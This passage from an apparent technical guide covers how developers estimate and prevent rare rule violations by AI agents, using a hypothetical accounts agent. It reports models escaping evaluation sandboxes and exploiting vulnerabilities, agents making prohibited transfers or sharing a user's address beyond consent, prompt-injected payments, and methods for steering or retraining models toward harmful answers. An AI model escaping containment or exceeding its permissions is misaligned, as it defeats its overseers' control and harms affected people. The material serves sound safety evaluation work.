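New abilities are the hardest to test with recorded traffic. If the older accounts agent had no tool for merging accounts, its recordings would contain few merge requests, because customers had no reason to ask. The new agent could replay every recorded conversation without a violation and then get its first thousand merge requests in the week after release.

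## How to estimate violations too rare to observe

The simplest estimate of a violation rate is the number of violations in a test divided by the number of episodes, n. If the true rate is p, the count averages np and typically varies by about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about

1/√(np)

Estimating a violation rate with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 observed violations. If the violation occurs once in a million episodes, observing that many takes about 100 million episodes. The accounts agent would need ten years to handle them, and at 10 cents each they would cost $10 million. For a one-in-a-billion event, Yang and colleagues estimate that about 100 billion runs are needed.

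Establishing an upper bound takes fewer episodes, since 3 million without a violation would support a rate below one in a million. But a clean test can't show how far below the bound the true rate lies, or whether a new version of the agent is ten times safer than the old one. Importance sampling, splitting, tail extrapolation and adversarial search are ways to try to learn about rare violations from far fewer runs, but they require things that plain sampling doesn't, such as access to the model's parameters or a measure of how close a run came to a violation.

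### Randomness in outputs and variation in inputs

An agent's violation rate is the average of its elicitation probabilities, whether the risk is spread over all inputs or concentrated in a few:

violation rate = E[p(x)]

Here x is an input drawn from the deployment distribution, and p(x) is its elicitation probability. Several recent methods hold x fixed and estimate p(x), so they account only for the randomness in the agent's outputs.

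The chance of a violation can vary enormously between inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst of the 25 alternatives. The first figure is too small to check by plain sampling, but the second is easy to check, and plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another customer words the request differently.

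Repeated runs of the same inputs would not change the accounts agent's bound, even if they gave p(x) exactly for every tested input, because they add no new inputs. To lower the bound, the developer needs more inputs, an assumption about how untested inputs resemble tested ones, or a method that searches the input distribution itself.

### How importance sampling works

In importance sampling, the developer builds an altered agent that breaks the rule often, samples from it, and reweights the results to recover the original agent's rate. With N runs, the estimate is

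(1/N) Σ w V, with w = π(y)/q(y)

As in off-policy evaluation, V is 1 for a run with a violation and 0 otherwise, and w is a likelihood ratio for the run's outputs y. Here the ratio is between the original agent (π) and the altered one (q). Unlike in off-policy evaluation, the developer can design the agent that produces the data.

Suppose that in one fixed conversation, the accounts agent can erase an account without consent through the deletion tool or a merge, with a total probability of one in a million. The developer tries two altered agents.

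| | Through the deletion tool | Through a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent's probability | 2 in 10 million | 8 in 10 million |
| Altered agent A's probability | 10% | 40% |
| Weight of each violation by A | 2 in 1 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Altered agent B's probability | 50% | 0.001% |
| Weight of each violation by B | 4 in 10 million | 0.08 |

In 1,000 runs, agent A breaks the rule about 500 times. Each violation has a weight of 0.000002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million. The typical error is about 3%, and 100 runs would be enough for an error of 10%.

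Agent B also breaks the rule about 500 times in 1,000 runs, but nearly always through the deletion tool. About 99% of the time, the 1,000 runs contain no merge, and the estimate is 2 in 10 million, a fifth of the true rate. In most other cases, they contain one merge, whose large weight makes the estimate about 80 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a developer who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get one that is too low.

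Yang and colleagues show where the error comes from. The squared relative error of the estimate is, on average,

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the altered agent's runs that contain a violation. D, the chi-square divergence, measures how unevenly the altered agent raises the probabilities of the different ways of breaking the rule. For agents A and B, r is about 50%, but D is zero for A and about 32,000 for B. An error of 10% would take about 6.4 million runs of agent B.

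The developer can't see this in the results. In a typical batch of 1,000 runs, all of agent B's violations have the same weight, so an error bar calculated from them would be as narrow as agent A's. Yang and colleagues warn that checks based on observed weights can't certify coverage of failures missing from the sample. One remedy is to build a separate altered agent for each known way of breaking the rule and add up the estimates, counting each run under only one of those ways, but the total will still omit violations that happen in ways nobody has listed.

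### Steering a model toward harmful answers

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by activation steering. They collect examples of safe and unsafe answers, average the model's internal activations over each set, and take the difference between the averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more common. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the altered model further from the original and makes the weights more uneven.

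To limit this, the researchers mix in some of the original model's probabilities at every token and switch entirely to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point using a tenth of the requests, then use the same settings for all of them.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests and used another language model to judge the answers. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with plain sampling of 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and they report that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

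The check is rough for probabilities this low, because 10,000 plain samples contain only about one harmful answer if the probability is 1 in 10,000. The judge's errors also matter more as harmful answers become rarer. If a model gave 10,000 answers to each request, all harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would still flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The accounts agent's developer can largely avoid this problem by comparing the database before and after each run instead of relying on a judge.

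The method requires the model's parameters, so a developer who rents a model through an API can't use it. It also hasn't been tried on agents. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to conversations with several turns, in which a simulated user replies to the altered model. The result would then depend on how well the simulated user represents real ones.

### Retraining a model to fail

Yang and colleagues change the model's parameters instead. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, repeatedly samples from the altered model and trains it to raise a score that should increase as the event becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and the software strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

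Training needs a separate score because the altered model almost never produces the event at first, so there would be nothing to reinforce. The score doesn't have to match the event exactly. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then destroys data, the researchers suggest rewarding delete commands in general. A score that also rewards harmless runs mainly wastes samples, but one that leaves out a way of failing can produce another agent B. For the accounts agent, a score based on the name of the deletion tool would not reward merges.

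The tests covered 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). In most of the events, a particular token appeared in the 10 to 50 tokens after a fixed prompt. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely, down to one in a billion. For GPT-2 Small and probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, plain sampling needed on average more than 800 times as much computing as the method, including the computing used to train the altered model.

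These savings apply to rough estimates. The strictest standard in the comparison required 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of about three of the true value. When the researchers drew only 128 samples after training, 95% of the estimates for a typical event fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

The method saved much less computation on more complicated events. The largest saving was 35-fold when three given tokens had to appear in a certain order, and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. The events in those two cases had probabilities of around one in a million. For the most common of the ordered events, which had a probability of 0.26%, training made the method use about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling.

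An unauthorized deletion resembles the complicated events more than the simple ones, because the agent has to find the account, wrongly conclude that it has consent, and call the tool. An agent's episode can also be thousands of tokens long, and long episodes make the weights more uneven, as in off-policy evaluation.

The calculation of the true probabilities may be more useful to the accounts agent's developer than the method itself. Instead of waiting for a token v to appear, Yang and colleagues add up the probability that the model assigned to it at each position until it appears:

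Σ p(v | text so far)

The average of this sum over many runs equals the probability that the token appears at all, and every run contributes to it, even if the token never appears. If the deletion tool's name starts with a distinctive token, the developer could record that token's probability whenever consent is missing. Even a test with no violations would then show whether the agent came close to calling the tool. This is less informative if the agent reasons in writing before it acts, because it has usually made its choice by the time it names a tool, so the recorded probability will be close to 0 or 100%.

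### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting avoids altering the agent. It divides the path to a violation into levels and estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next. If every violation has to pass through all K levels, then

P(violation) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(violation | level K)

Suppose the accounts agent concludes in 1 of 100 runs of a conversation that the customer wants to leave. In 1 of 100 of those runs, it skips the consent check, and in 1 of 100 of those, it completes the deletion. The probability of a violation is then one in a million. The developer first runs the agent 10,000 times, and in about 100 runs it concludes that the customer wants to leave. The test software saves the agent's state at that point in each of them and starts 10,000 new runs from the saved states. In about 100 of these, the agent skips the consent check,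 and the software again saves the states and starts 10,000 runs from them. About 100 of those end in a violation. This takes 30,000 runs in total, while plain sampling would need about 100 million to produce as many violations.

Those 100 violations provide less information than 100 independent ones would, because many of them share the same beginning. The estimate also leaves out any violation that bypasses a level. If the agent can erase an account through a merge without reaching the consent check, the software will discard those runs before the erasure happens. The estimate can also miss most violations if they come mainly from an unusual kind of first-level state that none of the 100 saved states represents.

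Engineers used splitting on simulated physical systems before anyone applied it to language models. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) describes splitting as a special case of a more general method. Splitting discards every run that falls short of the current level. Neural bridge sampling instead gives each run a weight of e^(−βd), where d is the distance from failure, and raises β in steps until runs that don't fail have almost no weight. Because the weights change smoothly, the software can use the gradient of the safety measure to steer simulated conditions toward failure.

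The researchers applied neural bridge sampling to rocket design and learned navigation systems, among other problems. The method requires a simulator and a known distribution of conditions, and it counts only failures within that distribution.

### Splitting in small language models

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a random input makes a given token the top choice of a model, using models with one, two and four layers. The models always picked their top token, so only the inputs were random. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton had measured them in an earlier study by running the models on more than 4 billion random inputs.

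Text is difficult to split into levels because changing one word can change the output completely. Parulekar and Liu therefore work with the activations in the model's last layer. Their score is the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit of any other token. At each level, they keep the activations with the best scores, copy them and make small random changes to the copies. A statistical model of the activations that ordinary inputs produce keeps these changes realistic.

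For the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often returned an estimate of zero because no sampled input triggered the token. Another method, which recombines parts of activations from different inputs, tended to overestimate. The splitting estimates centered most closely on the true values but were more scattered, and some were far too low because the statistical model gave the wrong frequency for extreme activations. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest events, since 4 billion inputs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event.

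Splitting generally scored better when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but the method that overestimates did better when underestimates were penalized more. The second kind of scoring fits a developer who wants to claim that an agent is safe, because an underestimate could lead customers to trust an unsafe agent, while a somewhat high estimate would only make the claim weaker than necessary.

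### Splitting without access to the model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. RareTrap turns random numbers into prompts of about 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small open model, the surrogate. It scores each response by its length or by how much it repeats itself. At each level, it keeps the most extreme tenth of the responses and makes small changes to the random numbers behind them. It accepts a change only if the new response still scores above that level.

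For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. After 3,700 prompts, the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 3.4 in 10,000. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one such response.

Eshra and colleagues caution that these figures do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. The result depends on the surrogate, because changing the surrogate changes the prompts. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses realistic prompts but can't measure very rare behavior. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

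Length works well as a score because every response has one. Whether the agent deleted an account without consent is a yes-or-no question, so almost every run would get the same score. The ideal score would be the probability that the current run will end in a violation, but Yang and colleagues point out that this probability, at the start of the run, is what the developer is trying to estimate. The developer therefore needs a substitute, such as a grader's rating of how close the agent came to skipping the consent check. The substitute works only if violations tend to develop from runs with high ratings.

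### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of tested inputs to forecast those of inputs that nobody has tested. They convert each probability into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. If the scores have what statisticians call a Gumbel tail, then the score that only 1 in n inputs exceeds follows a straight line for large n:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

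The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose the developer measures elicitation probabilities in 1,000 conversations. One conversation in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, one in 10,000 is a third of the way from one in a million to certainty. The line predicts that the probability will cover a third of the remaining distance with each further tenfold increase in the rarity of the conversations.

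| Conversations | Typical highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 10 million | 16% | Forecast |

Running each of the 1,000 conversations once would almost certainly produce no violations. But if the line still fits at that scale, 10 million conversations will contain about 13 violations. Most of them will come from conversations in which the agent would usually follow the rule.

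Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling.

The Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the probabilities.

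A forecast that is too low a third of the time can't serve as a 95% upper bound, but it can still help a developer decide which behaviors to investigate before release. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They did not study distribution shift, and their largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many requests as the test.

The forecast assumes that the straight line also holds for inputs the test did not include. Suppose 1 in 100,000 customers uses a phrase that always makes the accounts agent delete the account. A sample of 1,000 conversations would miss the phrase 99% of the time, and the ten highest scores would then show no sign of it. The phrase would cause 100 violations in 10 million conversations, in addition to the 13 in the forecast.

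The method also requires elicitation probabilities, which may be too small to measure by plain sampling, so Angell and colleagues estimate them by importance sampling. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the estimates from 30% of them closely predicted how likely the rest were to include a request above a given level of risk. This may be easier than predicting real traffic, because a random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

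### What adversarial search can and cannot show

Adversarial search looks for violations without trying to reproduce the deployment distribution. People or programs try many inputs and refine the ones that seem most promising. A single confirmed violation disproves the claim that the agent can't break the rule. A claim about the violation rate in deployment can still be true, because customers may never send that input.

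Researchers who test autonomous vehicles call this falsification. Sinha and colleagues contrast it with estimation, which measures how often failures occur. They argue that the frequency of failures is more informative in an open environment such as city driving, where it is trivial to show that failures exist. Jones and colleagues name another study of rare failures in autonomous driving, by Uesato and colleagues (2018), as a forerunner of their own forecasts for language models.

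A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret because its inputs aren't a random sample from deployment, so the rule of three doesn't apply. A million failed attempts may all be variations of one bad idea. Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss a behavior because it varies the wrong part of the input or stops at a result that is only promising. For the accounts agent, a search that rewrites only customers' messages will never reveal that a delayed database update causes unauthorized deletions.

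The developer can roughly gauge what a search is able to detect by planting weaknesses for it to find. For example, the developer can train several copies of the agent to break the rule under different secret conditions, such as a certain phrase or a certain order of tool results, and have people who don't know the conditions run the search. If they find eight of ten planted weaknesses, a failed search of the real agent is moderate evidence against similar weaknesses. It is little evidence against weaknesses triggered by tool results if the searchers found only the phrases. This test still doesn't yield a violation rate, and natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

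Sampling each input repeatedly can make a search more efficient. Angell and colleagues point out that many search programs draw only one answer per prompt, so they discard prompts that would have worked on another attempt. Forecasts can also help decide where to use computing power. Jones and colleagues predicted which of two models, one needing more computing power than the other, would find the more dangerous prompt within the same computing budget. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that did better more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

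Search is the most relevant method when the developer is worried about attackers. A fraudster who wants a competitor's account deleted will look for a message that works, however rarely ordinary customers would write it. To estimate accidental violations, the developer can start with a message found by search, look through old traffic for similar ones, estimate what share of customers write them, and multiply that share by the elicitation probability. If 1 in 50,000 customers writes something similar and the agent then breaks the rule 2% of the time, this weakness alone would cause about four violations in 10 million episodes.

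### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on the developer's access to the model. If the accounts agent runs on a rented model, the developer can use plain sampling, black-box splitting and adversarial search. If the developer has the model's parameters, they can use importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability in each kind of deletion decision, including the withdrawn consents and merges that the original test hardly covered. The developer still has to find out how often customers cause those situations.

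Plain sampling remains the safest basis for an upper bound at a stated confidence, especially with extra tests of the decisions that matter. The other methods can show that a rate is higher than expected, but when their estimates are low, the developer has to consider whether the method missed a way the agent can fail.

| Method | Access needed | Rarity tested so far | Best use | Main way it fails |
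|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Ability to run the agent | Limited by the number of runs | Upper bound on the violation rate | Too expensive for very rare violations |
| Importance sampling with steering | Model parameters and examples of violations | About 1 in 10,000 | Elicitation probability of a fixed input | Altered model rarely fails in some of the original's ways |
| Importance sampling with retraining | Model parameters and a score to train on | 1 in a billion for single tokens in small models | Elicitation probability of a fixed input | Score overlooks a way of failing |
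| Splitting on activations | Model parameters and a statistical model of activations | 1 in a billion in models of up to four layers | Failure rate over random inputs | Wrong assumptions about extreme activations |
| Black-box splitting | Prompts, responses and a graded score | About 1 in 10,000 | Comparing models on the same artificial prompts | Violations bypass the levels, or real prompts differ |
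| Tail extrapolation | Elicitation probabilities for many inputs | Up to 1,000 times as many inputs as in the test | Deciding what to investigate before release | Untested inputs don't follow the fitted line |
| Adversarial search | Prompts and responses, though parameters help | Any, but without a rate | Disproving "never" and finding weaknesses to fix | Search doesn't reach the weakness |

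## When zero can be guaranteed by restricting or verifying the agent

Training leaves every available action with some probability above zero, and no finite test can show otherwise. To guarantee zero unauthorized deletions, a developer has to make them impossible, whatever the accounts agent tries to do. The guarantee then depends on the software around the agent, which is often simple enough for engineers to inspect and sometimes simple enough to prove correct.

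### Taking the action away

The most direct way to guarantee zero violations is to remove the action that would cause them. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, models that could only write text could not make prohibited transfers, so their violation rate was zero by design. With tools, Mistral 7B, a small open model, followed the rules in ordinary scenarios but attempted or completed prohibited transfers in 76% of the ambiguous ones, so its compliance in ordinary scenarios would have been a poor reason to let it keep the tool.

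Without its deletion tool, the accounts agent could still erase an account through a merge, or through a database query if its login has the right to delete records. The developer therefore has to remove that right as well as the tool. But someone else must then handle the 200,000 deletion decisions expected each year.

The person who grants a permission also has to understand what it covers. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that a reviewer chose "Always" when Meta's Muse agent asked for permission, thinking it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Muse then accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address.

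### Isolation is also a claim

Developers often remove many actions by running an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to outside systems. This protects outsiders only if the sandbox is actually closed. In July 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their models had reached real systems during evaluations. According to Mint, OpenAI said its models had communicated through unauthorized channels and exploited vulnerabilities in an incident involving systems owned by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's tests that month differed because the evaluators had opened the internet connection on purpose.

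OpenAI announced stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. On August 31, Anthropic said it was confirming that its sandboxes were properly sealed and adding monitoring that can intervene in real time. In September, a review found a fourth Anthropic incident, from January. A developer who has heard of no escapes may therefore not have looked closely enough.

The accounts agent's developer can test the sandbox before testing the agent. Engineers can try to reach an outside server from inside by every route they know, and record all traffic at the boundary on a machine the agent can't alter. A thousand episodes without an escape are weak evidence that the sandbox is secure if the agent never tried to leave. A more capable agent may find a route that the engineers missed, so they should repeat these tests whenever the agent changes.

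### A check in front of the deletion tool

An enforcement layer keeps the action available but checks each attempt before it takes effect. For the accounts agent, the developer can make the deletion tool run only when the company's records contain the customer's consent. The check will block every unauthorized deletion, however often the agent attempts one. The guarantee no longer depends on the agent's behavior or the mix of customers, but the developer has to prove three things about the check.

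Every path to a deletion must pass through the check. About 2,000 of the yearly decisions involve merges, so if the check covers only the deletion tool, an agent with a 1% chance of a violation on each merge will still erase about 20 accounts a year. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a similar gap in a demonstration banking agent. The agent had a correct, tested authorization check for deposit accounts, but the services added later for loans, brokerage and client records never called it.

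The agent must also be unable to forge or alter the facts that the check uses. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. The system accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims, and each approval expires after one attempt. The agent can still get a false fact past the check if it can write a note in one system and read it back as a tool result. The accounts agent should therefore have no permission to edit consent records, and customers should enter their consent through a form that the agent can't fill in.

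Finally, the check must match the rule. A program that looks for any consent entry will miss a later withdrawal. A customer might also withdraw consent between the check and the deletion, so the database has to perform both steps as a single transaction that no other change can interrupt.

Missing information can also defeat a check. Yu and colleagues point out that when a fact is missing, a rule that requires it blocks the action, but a rule that forbids the action under some condition lets the action through. The code in Microsoft's article treats a record with no risk tier as "standard", so a new service that omitted the field would be unprotected. For the accounts agent, "delete only if valid consent is present" is safer than "refuse if consent is marked as withdrawn".

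*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states a theorem about when such safeguards work. A safeguard can stop only events that the system controls, and can base its decisions only on what it observes. A rule that the agent never deletes an account without consent can meet these conditions, but a rule that no account ever disappears without consent can't, because a disk failure or an employee could remove an account without going through the safeguard.

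### How prompts compare with coded rules

Microsoft tested its banking agent on 72 generated prompts. The agent gave out sensitive data or services without authorization in 8% of cases at first, 6% with a defensive prompt and 0% with a coded rule. The testing and enforcement software was also Microsoft's own, and the company says the figures don't estimate how often violations occur in real products. Zero violations in 72 prompts would only support an upper bound of 4.1% on the violation rate, so the case for the coded rule rests on how it works rather than on the count.

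Other researchers have measured larger differences. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without coded rules. Yu and colleagues at the company Corners tested their system on customer-service tasks, using an open model with 26 billion parameters.

| Study and setting | Unit | Violations with rules only in the prompt | Violations with coded rules |
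|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, airline, GPT-4o | Runs | 52% | 0% by construction |
| Hong and colleagues, airline, GPT-5 | Runs | 20% | 0% by construction |
| Hong and colleagues, medical records with manipulative users, GPT-5 | Runs | 62% | 0% by construction |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Calls that change data | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | Calls that change data | 30.8% | 6.9% |

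Hong and colleagues used the same checks to define violations and to block them, so their zeros are not measurements, and a mistake in a check would not appear in the results. Yu and colleagues scored their system against a separate, handwritten set of rules, which revealed what the enforced rules had missed. Of the 40 remaining violations in retail, 21 broke two clauses that the system had never turned into rules, five broke a third such clause, and 14 broke the requirement to get the user's confirmation. The system had a rule for confirmation but hadn't applied it to the tool for changing a customer's address, which accounted for most of the 14.

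Like the FORGE enforcement layer, the system can't prevent harm that the rules permit. In a simulated bank, attackers hid instructions in data the agent read. The checks blocked every payment to the attackers' account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed.

A check can also achieve zero violations by blocking useful work. One early rule from Yu and colleagues required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying customers. Another set the wrong conditions for requesting a payment and would have blocked 47 of 49 requests in successful runs. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, possibly because the error messages helped them find a permitted alternative. The effect on usefulness depends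 on the rules, so it has to be measured separately from violations.

Prompts still help when no check is available. Wu and Gong found that adding company rules to the prompt reduced violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases, even though the agents lacked some of the facts they needed to apply the rules. But an agent may break a rule without triggering an error. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), 78% of a low-cost agent's observed failures left incorrect data without producing an error message. The paper's coded checks prevent a known class of these failures but don't guarantee that the agent completes its task.

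### Rules that resist a coded check

Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for airline, in-car and medical agents, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Simple measures, such as checking a tool call's arguments or asking for confirmation, were enough for 88 of the 93. The 33 requirements that code could not enforce mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or common sense. The share may differ for real companies, because an AI model wrote the medical requirements and the other two sets came from benchmarks.

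The rule "Do not mislead the customer" is especially hard to enforce. A program can compare a stated refund with the amount in the database, but a misleading answer can consist entirely of true statements. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that no formal policy language yet allows a program to always decide whether natural-language content follows a rule. Developers instead use language models as classifiers, and these make errors.

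Microsoft's banking agent faced users who falsely claimed authority to pressure it, and no database field distinguished their requests from legitimate ones. On 120 new test cases, both a stricter prompt and a classifier reduced the recorded violations to zero. The agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate requests with the stricter prompt and 27% with the classifier, the same rate as the original agent. Neither result guarantees zero violations, because an unfamiliar request could still deceive the agent or the classifier.

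Developers can sometimes replace a vague rule with a narrower one that code can enforce. After a deletion, for example, the software could send the customer a fixed message generated from the database, so the agent can't misreport the result. The agent could still mislead the customer earlier in the conversation, so the developer can guarantee that the message is accurate but not that the agent never misleads the customer.

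### Proving an invariant

Formal verification means proving that a system is safe. One common method is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step.

Suppose an account is either open or deleted, and the customer either has or has not consented to its deletion. The invariant is that the account is never deleted without consent. A new account starts open without consent, so the invariant holds at the start. The customer can then give or withdraw consent, but the deletion tool works only while consent is present. None of these steps leads to an unauthorized deletion, so no sequence of them can, however long.

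If the developer adds a merge tool that can erase an account without consent and includes it in the model, the proof fails and reveals the missing check. If the developer leaves the tool out of the model, the proof still succeeds, but it only covers a system without that tool. The model must also describe the consent record correctly, since a proof that assumes only customers can write to it doesn't apply if the agent can too.

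Sometimes an action has to be blocked well before the violation. Suppose the agent can deactivate an account, and another program erases it 30 days later without checking consent again. If nobody can cancel the erasure, a customer could withdraw consent during those 30 days and still lose the account. Deactivation is therefore unsafe even when the customer has consented. The simplest solution is to make the second program check consent immediately before erasing the account.

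Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, show how to find such dangerous states by working backward. If U_h is the set of states to avoid at step h, then

U_h = U_{h+1} ∪ {s : every action in s can lead to U_{h+1}}

An action is safe at step h if none of its possible results belongs to U_{h+1}. A shield is an enforcement layer that lets the agent take only safe actions. To build this shield, the developer needs to know every possible result of each action, but not how likely each result is. If the developer omits a possible result, even a rare one, the shield can approve a dangerous action.

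### What verification of neural controllers can handle

Researchers also try to verify neural networks that control physical systems, often with barrier certificates, which extend the idea of an invariant to continuous quantities such as position and speed. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. If the system starts on the safe side and can never cross the barrier, it stays safe.

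These proofs become harder as networks grow. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods for learning both a barrier and a controller assume full knowledge of the system and rely heavily on logical solvers. The solvers' computing time can grow exponentially, so these methods scale poorly to deep networks.

Another approach is to calculate every state that the network and the physical system could reach together. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-delivery system, explains that approximation errors accumulate with each step, which limits these calculations to a finite period. It also describes how engineers can avoid this limit by first proving that a range of control actions keeps the system safe indefinitely, then verifying that the network always chooses an action within that range. Researchers have demonstrated this method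 on aircraft collision-avoidance benchmarks.

The accounts agent would be much harder to verify in this way because its input is free text, its language model is large, and nobody has a complete model of how customers respond. For the deletion rule, however, the developer needs to verify only the consent check, not the language model, and show that every deletion passes through that check.

### What "zero constraint violation" means in reinforcement learning

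Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee "zero constraint violation", but this guarantee often still allows forbidden events. The standard setting is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent's action distribution satisfies the constraint if its expected total cost V over an episode is at most a budget τ.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove that an agent can learn over K episodes while satisfying

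P(V_k ≤ τ for every episode k) ≥ 1 − δ

Here V_k is the expected cost of the action distribution used in episode k, and δ is a small chance that the guarantee fails. If each unauthorized deletion has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.001, an accounts agent that makes one unauthorized deletion per 1,000 episodes has "zero constraint violation", even though it would make about 10,000 in 10 million episodes.

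The developer can't solve this by setting τ to zero. The algorithm needs a known starting behavior whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below τ, and costs can't be negative. A very small τ also makes learning slow. The main term in the bound on reward lost during learning is proportional to √K/(τ − c₀), so shrinking the gap between τ and c₀ tenfold requires about 100 times as many episodes for the same bound on average loss.

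The algorithm starts with the known safe behavior and collects data. It adds a safety margin to each estimated cost and considers only behaviors whose estimated cost plus margin stays within the budget. As data accumulate, the margins shrink and more behaviors become available. If the developer knows that a safe behavior exists but not what it is, a second algorithm keeps the total excess cost below a fixed limit, but episodes below the budget can offset episodes above it in that total.

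Xiong and colleagues use a stricter measure. They add up the excess cost of every unsafe state the agent enters, and safe steps can't offset it. But they acknowledge that zero violations are impossible for their agent because it starts without knowing which actions are safe. It initially treats untried actions as safe and learns from the consequences. With high probability, the total violation grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so 100 times as many steps allow about ten times as much violation. An accounts agent trained this way would delete some accounts while learning not to, which is acceptable only in a simulation.

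*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to agents with several goals. It covers both the total cost of an episode and the cost at each step, but even the stepwise version limits only the expected cost. At the start of an episode, the algorithm may choose at random between the known safe behavior and a new one. Suppose the safe behavior has zero cost, the new one has an expected cost of 0.002, and the limit is 0.001. Choosing each half the time meets the limit on average, although every episode with the new behavior has an expected cost of twice the limit.

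| Result | What the constraint limits | What the learner must know | Violation during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | Expected total cost of an episode | A safe starting behavior | None, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2023 | Cost of each state the agent enters | That a safe course exists from the start | Grows more slowly than the number of steps |
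| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Expected cost of an episode or of a chosen step | A safe starting behavior | None, with probability at least 1 − δ |

If the developer doesn't know the starting behavior's cost, Li and colleagues' method can estimate it. If no safe behavior is known, the method guarantees only a fixed limit on the total violation. All three results also assume a finite set of states, and their bounds get worse as the number of states grows. An agent that reads free text has so many possible states that these bounds would have little practical use.

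### Estimating the risk of each action

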